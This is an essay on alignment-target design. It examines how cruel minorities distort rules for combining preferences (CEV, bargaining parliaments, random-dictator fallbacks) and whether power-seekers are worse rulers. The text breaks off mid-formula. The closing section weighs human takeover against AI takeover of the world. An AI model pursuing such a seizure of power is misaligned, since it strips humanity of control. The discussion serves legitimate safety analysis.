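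Habryka says the evidence has disappointed him whenever he has looked into research on people who enjoy hurting others, and that writers on the subject seem eager to find people who are simply evil. A commenter replied with court cases in which adults blackmailed children online into injuring themselves and told one another how much they enjoyed it. These cases show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

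Ordinary people may also be dangerous. Another commenter blames psychopaths for most of the worst harm in peaceful societies, but added in a later edit that if ordinary people had immense power, they would do most of the worst harm because there are so many more of them. They would act from everyday spite and greed as well as sadism. This matters for a lottery because it nearly always picks an ordinary person.

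| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | First reader | People who would hurt others for its own sake after idealisation |
| Below 5% | Third reader | People who would want large-scale suffering after reflection |
| About 1% | Fourth reader | People with more sadism than empathy when under no pressure |
| About 3% | Habryka | Chance that Putin wants torture for its own sake |
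| 6% to 12% | *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* | People whose current views count as fanatical |
| 11% to 25% | Survey in the same essay | People who now say that some of humanity should suffer forever |

### How much suffering counts

Two people who agree on all these shares can still disagree about whether the lottery is better than nothing. Ruthenis preferred extinction to a future under Putin because he thought the bad possibilities would be very bad. Another commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. This commenter was less certain about a paradise offered to people who already exist, because those people's goals matter too, and would accept some risk if everybody chose it without knowing who would suffer.

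Habryka assumed that some number of happy lives must outweigh one life of torture, and that the only question is how many. He defended this by asking whether you would accept a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The torture would take up about one part in three trillion of that life. Most people would probably accept, which suggests that they don't give suffering infinite weight.

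The commenter he was answering thought the example proved much less. The example assumes that an eternity of torture is no worse than a huge number of separate tenths of a second. But someone who has suffered for a year, and knows the suffering will never end, has an experience that could not fit into a tenth of a second. The example also assumes that we can add up good and bad moments across a life, and then across different people. A person may accept brief pain in exchange for her own happiness and still deny that her happiness could make up for someone else's endless agony.

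This seems a fair criticism of the example, though it doesn't show that infinite weight is right. Someone who gives even one victim infinite weight must prefer extinction to any future with the slightest chance of containing one, which includes nearly every future humans might create. Habryka conceded that almost any of these futures would look bad to a strict negative utilitarian. For such an evaluator, the aggregate may also be worse than nothing, and the choice between the lottery and the aggregate depends on which leads to less suffering.

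### An illustrative calculation

We can combine cruelty, waste and ordinary differences in values in one formula. Let $p$ be the share of people whose futures would be worse than nothing because of their cruelty, and let $-B$ be the average value of those futures. Let $q$ be the share who would leave nearly everything unused, for a value of about zero. If everyone else's future is worth $g$ on average, the expected value of the lottery is

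$$E = (1-p-q)\,g - pB$$

With idealised preferences, the aggregate is worth 1, so the loss is $1 - E$. Suppose $g = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$. If 1% of people are cruel and $B = 1$, then $E = 0.79 \times 0.8 - 0.01 = 0.622$, and the loss is about 38%. If 5% are cruel and $B = 10$, then $E = 0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and the loss is 90%.

| Cruel share $p$ | $B = 1$ | $B = 10$ | $B = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
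| 0.1% | 36% | 37% | 46% |
| 1% | 38% | 47% | 137% |
| 5% | 45% | 90% | 540% |

With no cruel people, the loss would still be 36%, because of unused resources and futures that are good but not ideal. Cruelty therefore accounts for only about two percentage points of the loss in the 38% case, but 54 points in the 90% case.

$B$ combines how much of the cosmos a cruel ruler would use for torment with how heavily the evaluator weighs that torment. In the earlier notation, $B = sw - (1-s)g$. A value of 10 could mean that the ruler fills the whole cosmos with torment ten times as bad as the best lives are good, or a tenth of the cosmos with torment about 107 times as bad. If Habryka is right that nearly all revenge would stay on one planet, the people who want revenge don't belong in $p$ unless the evaluator's $w$ is astronomically large.

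The lottery is worse than an empty universe when

$$B > \frac{(1-p-q)\,g}{p}$$

This threshold is about 63 if 1% of people are cruel, and 12 if 5% are. Waste also lowers it. With $p = 0.01$, the threshold falls to about 7 if 90% of people would leave the cosmos unused because they have no wishes on that scale. The loss is then 94% even with $B = 1$, and nearly all of it is due to people who mean no harm.

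For actual preferences, all four numbers may be different, and we have to divide the lottery's value by $A$, the value of the aggregate of actual preferences. Suppose that 12% of people are cruel, roughly as in the American and British surveys, and that each would act on their cruelty across the cosmos with $B = 1$. Suppose also that half of all people would leave the cosmos unused, that $g$ is only 0.5 because people act on their mistakes, and that $A = 0.4$. Then $E = 0.38 \times 0.5 - 0.12 = 0.07$, and the loss is $1 - 0.07/0.4$, or about 83%. With $B = 10$, the lottery is worth −1.01 and the loss is about 353%.

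Taking the survey at face value is pessimistic, since few respondents can have been thinking of galaxies. If only a tenth of those who favoured punishment would really inflict it on that scale, $p$ is 1.2%. With $B = 1$ again, $E$ rises to 0.232 and the loss falls to 42%. That is close to the 38% loss for idealised preferences, but reflection still greatly improves the future itself, raising the lottery's value from 0.232 to 0.622.

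The result is also very sensitive to $A$, which depends partly on the cruel minority, since their wishes go into the aggregate too. Suppose that, in the case with an 83% loss, they spoiled the aggregate's future enough to lower $A$ from 0.4 to 0.1. The lottery's loss would then be only 30%, although the random ruler's future would be as bad as before.

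## Rules for combining people when some want others harmed

The damage the cruel minority does to the aggregate depends on the rule for combining people's preferences. So far the aggregate has mostly been a sum of everyone's utilities. Other rules sound just as reasonable, but some lead to futures worse than most people would have chosen on their own.

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, examines several of these rules in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). He assumes we know exactly what each person wants, so any failure must come from the rule itself.

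### Adding up rescaled utilities

A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up utilities, was more relevant to CEV than Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's preferences based only on their rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

If we could compare people's feelings directly and add them up, a few sadists would have little effect on the total. One reader of Tomasik's essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* wasn't worried about people who want others tortured forever, because they want it much less than the victims want to avoid it. That is plausible for one torturer and one victim, but the combined enjoyment of a billion spectators who each like the torture slightly could still outweigh one person's agony.

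If we can't, we have to rescale everyone's utilities. Making each person's utilities add up to 1 favours fanatics, as we saw earlier. So does giving everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Cederborg tests this second method on Bob, who wants exactly one future and considers all others equally worthless. If there are $N$ futures and Bob gives his favourite 1 and the rest 0, his standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Rescaling it to 1 makes his favourite worth about $\sqrt{N}$. An ordinary person might find half the futures nearly perfect and the other half nearly as bad as possible. Her standard deviation is ½, so after rescaling, the gap between her best and worst futures is 2.

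Bob therefore outvotes up to $\sqrt{N}/2$ ordinary people. He can outvote all eight billion if $N$ is above about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$. There are far more possible futures than that, so he gets his favourite even if everyone else thinks it is the worst one.

We could instead give each person's worst future 0 and their best future 1. Bob then has no more influence than anyone else, but the fear of hell distorts the result. Suppose 99 people out of 100 value heaven at 1, an empty universe at 0 and hell at −100. On the new scale these become 1, about 0.99 and 0. The hundredth person likes the empty universe most and heaven least, so these get 1 and 0. Heaven totals 99, while the empty universe totals $99 \times 0.9901 + 1 \approx 99.02$ and wins. If a randomly chosen person decided instead, heaven would have a 99% chance of being picked.

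### Majority rule

Majority rule needs only people's rankings of possible futures. A voting rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it selects any future that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, and many rules do. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be quite nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that satisfies the criterion would then select a future in which the AI does this, however little the majority cares about it.

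Suppose a peaceful future is worth 1 to everybody, while persecution is worth 1.01 to each member of a 51% majority and −100 to each member of the minority. Majority rule would choose persecution, which has an average value of about −48. A ruler picked at random would choose persecution only 51% of the time if members of the minority would choose peace, so picking one has an average value of about −24, which is still terrible but half as bad as majority rule.

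In ordinary politics, a majority that hardly cares wouldn't risk a civil war for such a small benefit, but with an all-powerful AI on its side, it wouldn't face that risk.

### Requiring consensus

Another option is to act only where people agree, as CEV does. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody wants the AI to stop people from being turned into paperclips, so it should do that, but it shouldn't interfere with pizza toppings.

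It is hard to decide how much agreement to require. Suppose 1% of people oppose a cure for ageing because they think death gives life its meaning. Requiring 99.5% agreement to act would let them deny the cure to everyone, but requiring only 90% would let 90% of people agree to rob the rest. Yudkowsky suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That would protect the people who might be robbed, but it wouldn't help those who want the cure.

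The strictest version lets the AI act only if nobody ends up worse off, by their own standards, than they would have been without it. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, suggested a limit like this in a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*. It would protect heretics from fanatics who want them tortured, because torture would make the heretics worse off.

Cederborg thinks that no action would ever pass this test. Suppose a fanatic believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that it would be better to have no such AI than one that neglects its duty. Any powerful AI would then make either the fanatic worse off, by leaving heretics alone, or the heretics worse off, by punishing them. One fanatic and one heretic among eight billion people are enough to block every action.

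One reader replied with an example in which nine heretics and a fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he still gains the equivalent of two cakes, so everybody is better off. Enemies can therefore agree when there is enough to share, but only if a large enough gain for themselves would make up for what they dislike, and no gain would be large enough for Cederborg's fanatic.

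The reader eventually accepted that this fanatic would block everything, and proposed asking instead whether people are worse off than in a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg answered that another fanatic might not regard an inactive AI as ruling anything, and so would still object once it acted. The reader found this less convincing. The second fanatic's opinion is rather contrived, but a rule that requires unanimity fails if even one person holds it.

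When nothing passes, people get the future they would have had without the AI. They lose everything the AI could have added, but this outcome isn't a catastrophe in itself.

### A parliament with a lottery behind it

A majority would have to take other people seriously if it weren't certain to win. Bostrom's parliament, discussed earlier as a way for one person's conflicting selves to negotiate, removes that certainty. He proposed it in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates, who must act as if an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning, although the parliament doesn't actually decide by lottery.

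Arbital later suggested a similar parliament for CEV, with delegates who represent people's extrapolated wishes. If talks fail, each delegate votes for the future their own person likes best, and a randomly drawn member then rules.

This gives small groups something to bargain with. The 51% who would quite enjoy persecuting the others now face a 49% chance of losing control, so they should readily drop the idea. Arbital's example is an animal-rights activist, whose delegate can concentrate on protecting animals and give way on other matters. Few people would get much out of hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that feels strongly should be able to prevent it.

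People who want to hurt others also have something to bargain with. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who want to punish everyone else as severely as possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. Everyone else's delegates fear even a small chance of this so much that they would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain.

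The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for $10^{15}$ subjective years. The maximum punishment is so much worse than this that the bargaining procedure treats the heretic as almost indifferent between this outcome and their favourite future.

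Bostrom's original parliament was much less exposed to this problem, because a person torn between several moral theories is unlikely to believe in one that demands torturing others. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt the rest.

One reader pointed out that the problem can also arise in a small group. Suppose four friends want to share a cake, which is worth 1 to each of them, and a fifth wants to give them all a severe beating, which is worth −10 to each. If they draw a name to decide who gets their way, each of the four expects $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$. The four would rather accept a milder beating worth −1 to each. The fifth would agree too, if he prefers giving a mild beating for certain to a one-in-five chance of giving a severe one.

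#### The 1% example

Now suppose that 1% of humanity would create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% would each create heaven, the fallback is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

An empty universe is worth 0, so the 99% would prefer it to letting the talks fail. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% can "steal the entire future".

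The example comes from Yudkowsky, who added it to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023 in a note signed with his initials. A reader later quoted the note under Cederborg's post. In it, he credits Cederborg with the objection and accepts it as more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback, a proposal that had by then been public for about seven years. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

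If the 1% take everything, the aggregate's future is worth about 0, even though nearly everyone would have produced a future worth 1 if they had ruled alone. The lottery is only 0.01 worse than the aggregate because the aggregate is so bad.

However, the example shows only how much the 99% would be willing to give up. Suppose the fanatics value hell at 1, get nothing from other people's heaven, and would value the whole cosmos at 0.5 if they could use it only for harmless pleasures. Suppose also that everyone's value is proportional to their share. The fallback is worth 0.01 to the fanatics, so they would settle for anything above 2% of the cosmos. The others would hand over all of it if they had to, so the deal could give the fanatics anything from 2% to 100%.

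The deal's place in this range depends on how the delegates bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. The fanatics get about 3% if each person's gain is a separate factor in the product, but just over half if they and the others bargain as two equal parties.

Fanatics who don't care about harmless pleasures are harder to satisfy. If they want only suffering, in proportion to its amount, they will insist on turning at least 1% of the cosmos into hell. The total value is then $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, the same as the fallback, so no deal can make both sides better off.

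The fanatics can't gain influence by pretending to be cruel, because the delegates represent what people really want. But someone could gain it by actually becoming more hateful before the extrapolation begins.

### Choosing another fallback

Yudkowsky rejects the lottery in his note but doesn't name a replacement. Removing the lottery without replacing it would bring back majority rule, which would again let the 51% do whatever they liked to the 49%.

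An equal split of the cosmos would be safer for everyone who has a delegate. If each person controls their own share and nobody can enter anyone else's, a fanatic can't torture Ben, but can still create new victims in his own share. If 1% of people do this and the others create heaven, the total is again −0.01. The split is therefore no better than the lottery for an evaluator who also cares about the new victims. Forbidding people to create victims would solve this, but the rule would then no longer be just a neutral division of resources.

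Using the world without the AI as the fallback also removes the threat of a fanatical ruler. But if any one person can insist on this fallback, a fanatic whom no offer would satisfy can block any agreement. If a majority can override people who insist on it, someone has to decide how large that majority must be and what it may do to them.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg's own repair restricts which wishes go into the bargaining. The AI considers a wish about Steve only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if he would approve of including it. The same rule protects everyone else. Fanatics can no longer threaten Steve with the maximum punishment, because their wish to punish him is excluded.

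Such an AI would sometimes have to disregard what the group wants. Cederborg illustrates this with Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to change Dave so that he stops liking it, and they all agree that this is the will of the group. An AI that gives Dave a say would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both give Dave a say and carry out the group's will, and that individuals should prefer an AI that gives them a say. Disregarding the group seems to lose little in Dave's case, but it would lose much more if other people's wishes about Dave were reasonable.

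The rule also depends heavily on definitions. An inquisitor who burns heretics because he believes it saves their souls could sincerely say he is concerned for their well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would prevent abuses like this, and idealisation should help if the inquisitor's belief is false.

Deciding whom a wish is about may be harder. If Steve wants to create and enslave new people, other people's wish to stop him is partly about Steve, and he wouldn't approve of including it. We could instead treat the wish as being about the slaves, but the rule gives a say only to people whom the AI extrapolates, and the slaves don't exist yet. Sadists who would rather create new victims than hurt existing people could therefore escape the rule.

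### Leaving hostile wishes out

Harsanyi argued in 1977 that the sum of people's preferences should leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our reason for counting other people's wishes should be goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. The sadist's other wishes still go into the sum. Harsanyi was already using the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, so he didn't rely on reflection alone to remove malice.

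Excluding malice conflicts with a premise of his theorem, that the aggregate must be indifferent whenever every person is. Suppose Ann would be equally happy to get a cake or to see Ben's old statue fall over, and nobody else, including Ben, cares about either. If we ignore her malice, the cake is better, even though everyone is indifferent between the two. The theorem can still justify adding up the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but not people's actual preferences.

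A reader of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* proposed a similar filter. The AI would ignore any wish that Dave suffer, but people could still want him to stop cracking his knuckles. If somebody merely likes the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show them a convincing illusion. Cederborg replied that banning a list of bad motives isn't enough, because a fanatic who doesn't want Dave to suffer might still demand a treatment that Dave finds unbearable. If everybody has a veto, even wishes that involve no other people can cause deadlock, for example when two believers make incompatible demands about how the AI must treat a sacred object.

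Arbital describes a more elaborate filter, in case 90% of people turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would let themselves create artificial people and hurt them. It has three stages:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead to. The extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project can then approve or reject the result, but not edit it.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
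3. The contributors' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the new result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

Arbital defends the second stage as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others leave that part of him out. This answers him, but it doesn't show that the filter is neutral. The contributors also get a veto that nobody else has.

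Commenters on Tomasik's essay raised two general objections to exclusion. One said that it treats people unequally and would start a race to build the AI first, because each group would want to decide whose values count. Another asked where the programmers should draw the line once their own values can override everybody else's. Both objections are serious, but a designer who includes malice also makes a value judgment, that a sadist's pleasure deserves to count.

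The line is also hard to draw because envy and the desire for revenge are common. Wanting to be richer than one's neighbours is partly wanting them to have less. A strict filter could remove many wishes of people who would never hurt anyone, while a lenient one might allow a demand for endless punishment that someone describes as justice.

For a fair comparison, any filter applied to the aggregate must also be applied to the lottery. In the 1% example, a random ruler whose malice has been removed might create heaven every time, which would make the lottery worth about 1 instead of −0.01. Comparing a filtered aggregate with an unfiltered ruler would credit the aggregate with an improvement that comes from the filter.

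### Whose minds count

Tomasik thinks the designer's values affect the result even earlier, when the designer chooses which minds to extrapolate. He asks why CEV should include all living humans but not animals, the dead, people who might have been born, or minds that want to maximise paperclips or suffering. He would favour a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but humanity's values aren't his. Some people want to spread life through the universe however much it suffers, and others believe that sinful children should burn forever.

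Tomasik hopes that some of these wishes would disappear if people understood what they involve. He doesn't expect them all to, because people who have thought a lot about issues like abortion still disagree. He has since become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV. In a later note, he says that cooperation means giving up some of what you want to avoid ending up with nothing.

One commenter objected that the result isn't completely arbitrary, because the values CEV could produce are a small and relatively good part of all possible values. Another replied that this doesn't limit the designer much, because a designer who wants particular values to win can extrapolate only the people who already hold them.

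Arbital defends extrapolating everyone now alive as the obvious option for people to agree on when each would prefer a different list of whom to include. If humanity ought to care about animals or the dead, extrapolated humans will realise this and act on it. If including them would be a mistake, writing them into the procedure would make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences, and might vote to rule as emperors over other suffering animals.

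Arbital acknowledges that arguments of this kind would also allow the programmers to extrapolate only themselves, since they too might decide on reflection to care about everybody else. Its reason for treating the cases differently is that living people can object and withdraw their support, while animals and the dead can't. But it also includes babies and uncontacted tribes, who can't object either, and one of its reasons is that they will live in the future the AI creates. Many animals will live in that future too. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for extrapolating sentient non-humans as well.

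Who gets delegates matters most for those whom others might want to hurt. If animals and minds that don't exist yet have no delegates, they depend on humans who care enough to use their bargaining power to protect them. A cruel or careless majority might create far more new minds than there are people alive today.

Counting everyone equally also rewards people who copy themselves. In the discussion of Tomasik's essay, one commenter pointed out that somebody who copies himself fast enough could dominate almost any aggregate. He would dominate the lottery too, since each copy would be another entry. Another commenter suggested that humanity's extrapolated wishes, if computed before people began racing to copy themselves, might give copies less weight or ban copying. That could work, but only if nobody has already inflated the list of people used in that first calculation.

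### What idealisation changes

Reflection might remove hostile wishes before anyone combines people's preferences, and how many it must remove depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose 100 million people now want to torture heretics, and reflection changes the minds of all but one in a million of them. The remaining 100 people are one in 80 million of the world's population. In the parliament, they make the fallback worse than an empty universe only if hell is at least about 80 million times as bad as heaven is good.

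Under the strictest consensus rule, one fanatic can still block everything, so changing the minds of the other 99,999,900 achieves nothing. Summing everyone's utilities after scaling them to the same standard deviation is just as vulnerable, because a single Bob can outweigh everyone else.

The reader who gave the cake example put the chance that the fanatic's beliefs wouldn't survive extrapolation at about 20%. He had suggested, for example, that heresy might mean nothing once everybody knows the truth about the universe. Cederborg expects such views to be more stable. The fanatic he describes considers an AI evil if it fails to punish, whatever good it does. Learning more facts wouldn't change this, and neither would discovering an objective morality, unless the fanatic also wanted to follow it. Neither Cederborg nor the reader has evidence about how real fanatics would reflect, but Cederborg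 is right that the average fanatic doesn't matter if one is enough.

Idealisation could also make the remaining hostility harder to deal with. Cederborg accepts that some of today's fanatics would give up their principles for a really nice cake, but a fanatic who has made all his wishes consistent might not trade them for anything. He would know which punishments are the worst, and his victims would know what they had to fear. In the parliament, the others would concede more because of that knowledge. Majority rule could become more dangerous too, because people who value agreeing with the majority might form a bloc after extrapolation.

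Cederborg thinks it would be a mistake to adjust the idealisation process until no fanatics are left, even though so much depends on the last few. This is partly because a process that rewrites one person's values may have unforeseen effects on everyone else's. He would rather extrapolate the fanatic's values honestly and then give the intended victims a say over wishes about them. Designers who adjusted the process would also be excluding hostile wishes without admitting it, because they would be building their own values into the definition of reflection.

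## From a random person to the people who gain power

A lone ruler of the far future will probably be somebody who wanted power and beat others to it, since nobody will choose the ruler by lottery. A lottery over eight billion people would almost never pick one of the last hundred fanatics, but one of them might win a struggle for power if fanatics try harder than other people. The struggle may favour certain kinds of people, holding power may change whoever wins, and the winner may never do the learning and reflecting that idealised preferences assume.

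### Who gets to the top

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that autocrats are probably worse than average, but he thinks the struggle for power selects mainly for competence. He also thinks a ruler needs a largely intact mind to do the job, which rules out the most deranged fanatics. Because people often believe that enemy leaders are evil and their own are just, a ruler's reputation abroad is also poor evidence of his character.

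Selection for competence doesn't guarantee a mild ruler, though. Suppose that competence $C$ and ruthlessness $R$ follow bell curves, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are unrelated. Suppose also that people rise to power according to the score

$$P = \frac{3C + R}{\sqrt{10}}$$

in which competence counts three times as much as ruthlessness. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ keeps the standard deviation of $P$ at 1, and the correlation between $P$ and $R$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. People whose scores are in the top one in a million are on average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean on $P$. Their average ruthlessness is therefore $0.32 \times 4.95 \approx 1.6$, which is higher than that of about 94% of people. Habryka's own guess, that Putin is at roughly the 90th percentile of evil, would fit a score in which competence counts nearly four times as much.

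One commenter under Habryka's essay denied that we can separate competence from ruthlessness. The commenter argued that the competence that takes someone to the top is largely skill at stopping rivals from combining against him, and that Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup. If the two traits have a correlation of just 0.3 in the example, the average ruthlessness of the top one in a million rises to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, higher than 99.7% of people.

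People also decide whether to compete for power. Anyone with a lot of power inevitably hurts some people and fails to help others. Another commenter observed that this weighs on most people and scares many away from power, but doesn't deter those who don't care.

*What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, gathers some evidence on how strong these effects are in practice. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a 1-to-5 scale of general malevolence. A meta-analysis of 16 samples estimated the rate of psychopathy at about 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. Another study of 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and having a job supervising others.

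Psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is also associated with prison and homelessness, so it doesn't always help people get ahead. One study of psychopaths in business found that they managed people badly and got poor reviews from their subordinates, but communicated well and were good at strategic thinking. A struggle for power may therefore eliminate impulsive people and favour cold, patient ones, who would be more dangerous as rulers.

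None of these studies measured anybody with absolute power. Many relied on what people said about themselves, and an ambitious politician has reason to lie. *What is malevolence?* also warns that most of the data come from Western democracies. Some autocracies might select so strongly for malevolence that it hardly matters how common the trait is in the population.

In the earlier illustration, a fifth of people would leave the cosmos unused, 1% were cruel enough to produce a future worth −10, and everyone else would produce one worth 0.8. The loss was 47%. Now suppose that cruel people are over-represented among rulers by a factor of about 2.9, as psychopaths are in those professional groups. Then 2.9% of rulers are cruel, the average value is $0.771 \times 0.8 - 0.29 \approx 0.33$, and the loss is 67%. If selection multiplies the cruel share by ten, the loss is 144%. But if a cruel ruler's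 future is worth only −1, multiplying the share by 2.9 raises the loss only from 38% to 41%. Selection for cruelty therefore matters most to evaluators who expect cruel rulers to use a lot of the cosmos for torment, or who give that torment great weight.

### What holding power does to a ruler

If rulers are cruel mainly because their position requires it, as Habryka believes, they should become kinder once nobody can overthrow them. Sotala argued the opposite in a comment on the same essay, saying that people who are still gaining power have to control their worst impulses and can stop once they feel secure. He pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became much more brutal and strange once the checks on their power disappeared.

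Both accounts could be right about different people, because some rulers are cruel only to keep power and others restrain themselves only for that reason. Stalin's case is hard to interpret because he may never have felt safe. A clearer example would be cruelty that did nothing to protect the ruler. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* says that Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Executing the plotters may have deterred others, but rewatching the film couldn't. Speer isn't an ideal witness, though, because he had good reason to distance himself from Hitler after the war.

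Rulers can also treat people well because they need them. One of Habryka's commenters noted that even dictators now need most people to be healthy and educated enough to work, and would lose this reason to look after them if machines did all the work. The commenter still expected Putin to provide for ethnic Russians, because he probably cares about them slightly, and with so much wealth even slight concern would be enough to make them fantastically rich. This would not protect people he doesn't care about at all.

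It is hard to separate what power does to people from the kind of people who seek it. Heirs offer a rough test, since they get power by birth and are in that respect closer to a random draw. Kim Jong-il inherited a dictatorship from his father and kept it brutal. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited Franco's powers and helped turn the country into a democracy. Althaus and Baumann count Kim among rulers with malevolent traits and Juan Carlos among those who did relatively well. Two examples are too few to show how heirs behave on average, but they do show that inheriting power doesn't make everyone a tyrant. Heirs also differ from ordinary people because they grow up at court and may still have to fight off rivals.

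Althaus and Baumann also cite the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), who studied national leaders who died in office. The timing of a death from illness or accident usually has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is evidence that the leader made a difference. Jones and Olken found such changes, most clearly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

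The finding suggests that a ruler's own beliefs and character still matter a great deal, and that they matter more when nobody can overrule him. If absolute power made all rulers behave alike, replacing one with another would change little. The finding doesn't show whether power makes people better or worse. Economic growth is also very different from the value of the far future, and a ruler can promote growth while torturing his opponents.

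Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did more good. That would make character look more important than it was. They still think the character of individual leaders can make a substantial difference, at least in autocracies.

### Would a ruler reflect?

Nobody can make an absolute ruler reflect, and if he refuses, his actual preferences decide the future. In one of the earlier illustrations, a random person's idealised preferences were worth 0.622 on average and their actual preferences 0.232. With those values, the average loss compared with the aggregate of idealised preferences is about 38% if all rulers reflect, 57% if half do (an average value of 0.427), and 77% if none do.

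Stein-Perlman worried that somebody like Putin would never reflect, but Habryka found it hard to imagine him stagnating like that for thousands of years. A ruler who doesn't want to die could change as slowly as he liked, and Habryka thinks staying the same for that long would take effort.

A ruler might lock in his current values. One commenter pointed out that doing so is rational by those values, since he might otherwise come to want different things.

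Habryka's argument from time is strong only if this doesn't happen. Suppose that in each century a ruler has a 1% chance of starting to examine his values. The chance that he does so within 10,000 years is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and within 100,000 years it is almost 100%. Now suppose that in each century he also has a 4% chance of locking his values in before he has examined them. The chance that he ever examines them is then only about

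$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.04} = 20\%$$

and giving him more time won't increase it.

The struggle for power may also favour people who find reflection especially difficult. Another commenter expected narcissists to avoid reflection because it hurts, and to seek ever more admiration while believing that they were growing wiser. *What is malevolence?* describes the cult leader Amy Carlson, who usually believed that she was a goddess. In at least two brief moments of insight, once in tears in front of her followers, she admitted that she was an ordinary human being.

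On the other hand, many people with dark traits don't like having them. In one study the essay cites, even people with relatively high levels of these traits rated them below the midpoint of a likeability scale. A ruler who dislikes his own ruthlessness has a reason to change it once he no longer needs it. But in other papers the essay cites, people with these traits don't want to change. Some psychologists also think many dictators had malignant narcissism, which includes being comfortable with one's own sadism.

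Good advice would help only if the ruler listened to it. One commenter suggested that a dictator used to flatterers could make a terrible decision even if his AI advisers were honest with him. Habryka limits his claim to a ruler whose AI is both powerful and faithful to what the ruler really wants, and he expects most real situations in which Putin gained such power to be "much dumber" than that.

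A ruler could also leave moral reflection to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. But a ruler who hates having his convictions challenged is unlikely to give power to a system that might come to reject them.

Another reader of Habryka's essay thought that many ordinary people in any country have no interest in examining their values, and that Putin isn't unusual. If so, a person drawn at random might refuse to reflect too. The same reader noted that many people who were good at gaining and keeping power have been terrible at philosophy, so the competence that Habryka relies on may not help with reflection. Selection for power would then do little to change the chance that a ruler reflects, though it could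 still change what he wants if he doesn't.

### A human ruler compared with an AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to seize the whole world would be worse than an AI system that seized it for itself, though he calls his note rough. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and daily life still rewards subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers can monitor AI systems much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour.

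Davidson thought that the AI systems of early 2025 were already kinder, more patient and more honest than people. He warned that later systems might be less so, because developers would train them largely on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness.

The comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would seize the world, since an average person or an average system wouldn't. We know that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, whereas a future AI system might have completely alien goals. The systems that seize power might therefore be much worse than the people who do, even if the average system is better than the average person.

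Suppose the futures that different people would create have an average value of 0.5 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, while those that AI systems would create have a higher average, 0.7, but a standard deviation of 0.6. If power goes only to those whose futures would be worth less than 0.2, the average future is worth about 0.11 under a human and about −0.14 under an AI system. Human values vary less, so even the worst people are closer to their average.

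Davidson then corrects this picture. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want for the distant future. A person could want a wonderful future for everybody and break every rule to bring it about. In the example, about 7% of people would create futures worth less than 0.2. Suppose instead that power goes to the 7% with the least respect for rules, and that the correlation between respect for rules and the value of a person's future is $\rho$. The average value of a future under one of these people is about

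$$0.5 - 0.2 \times 1.94\rho$$

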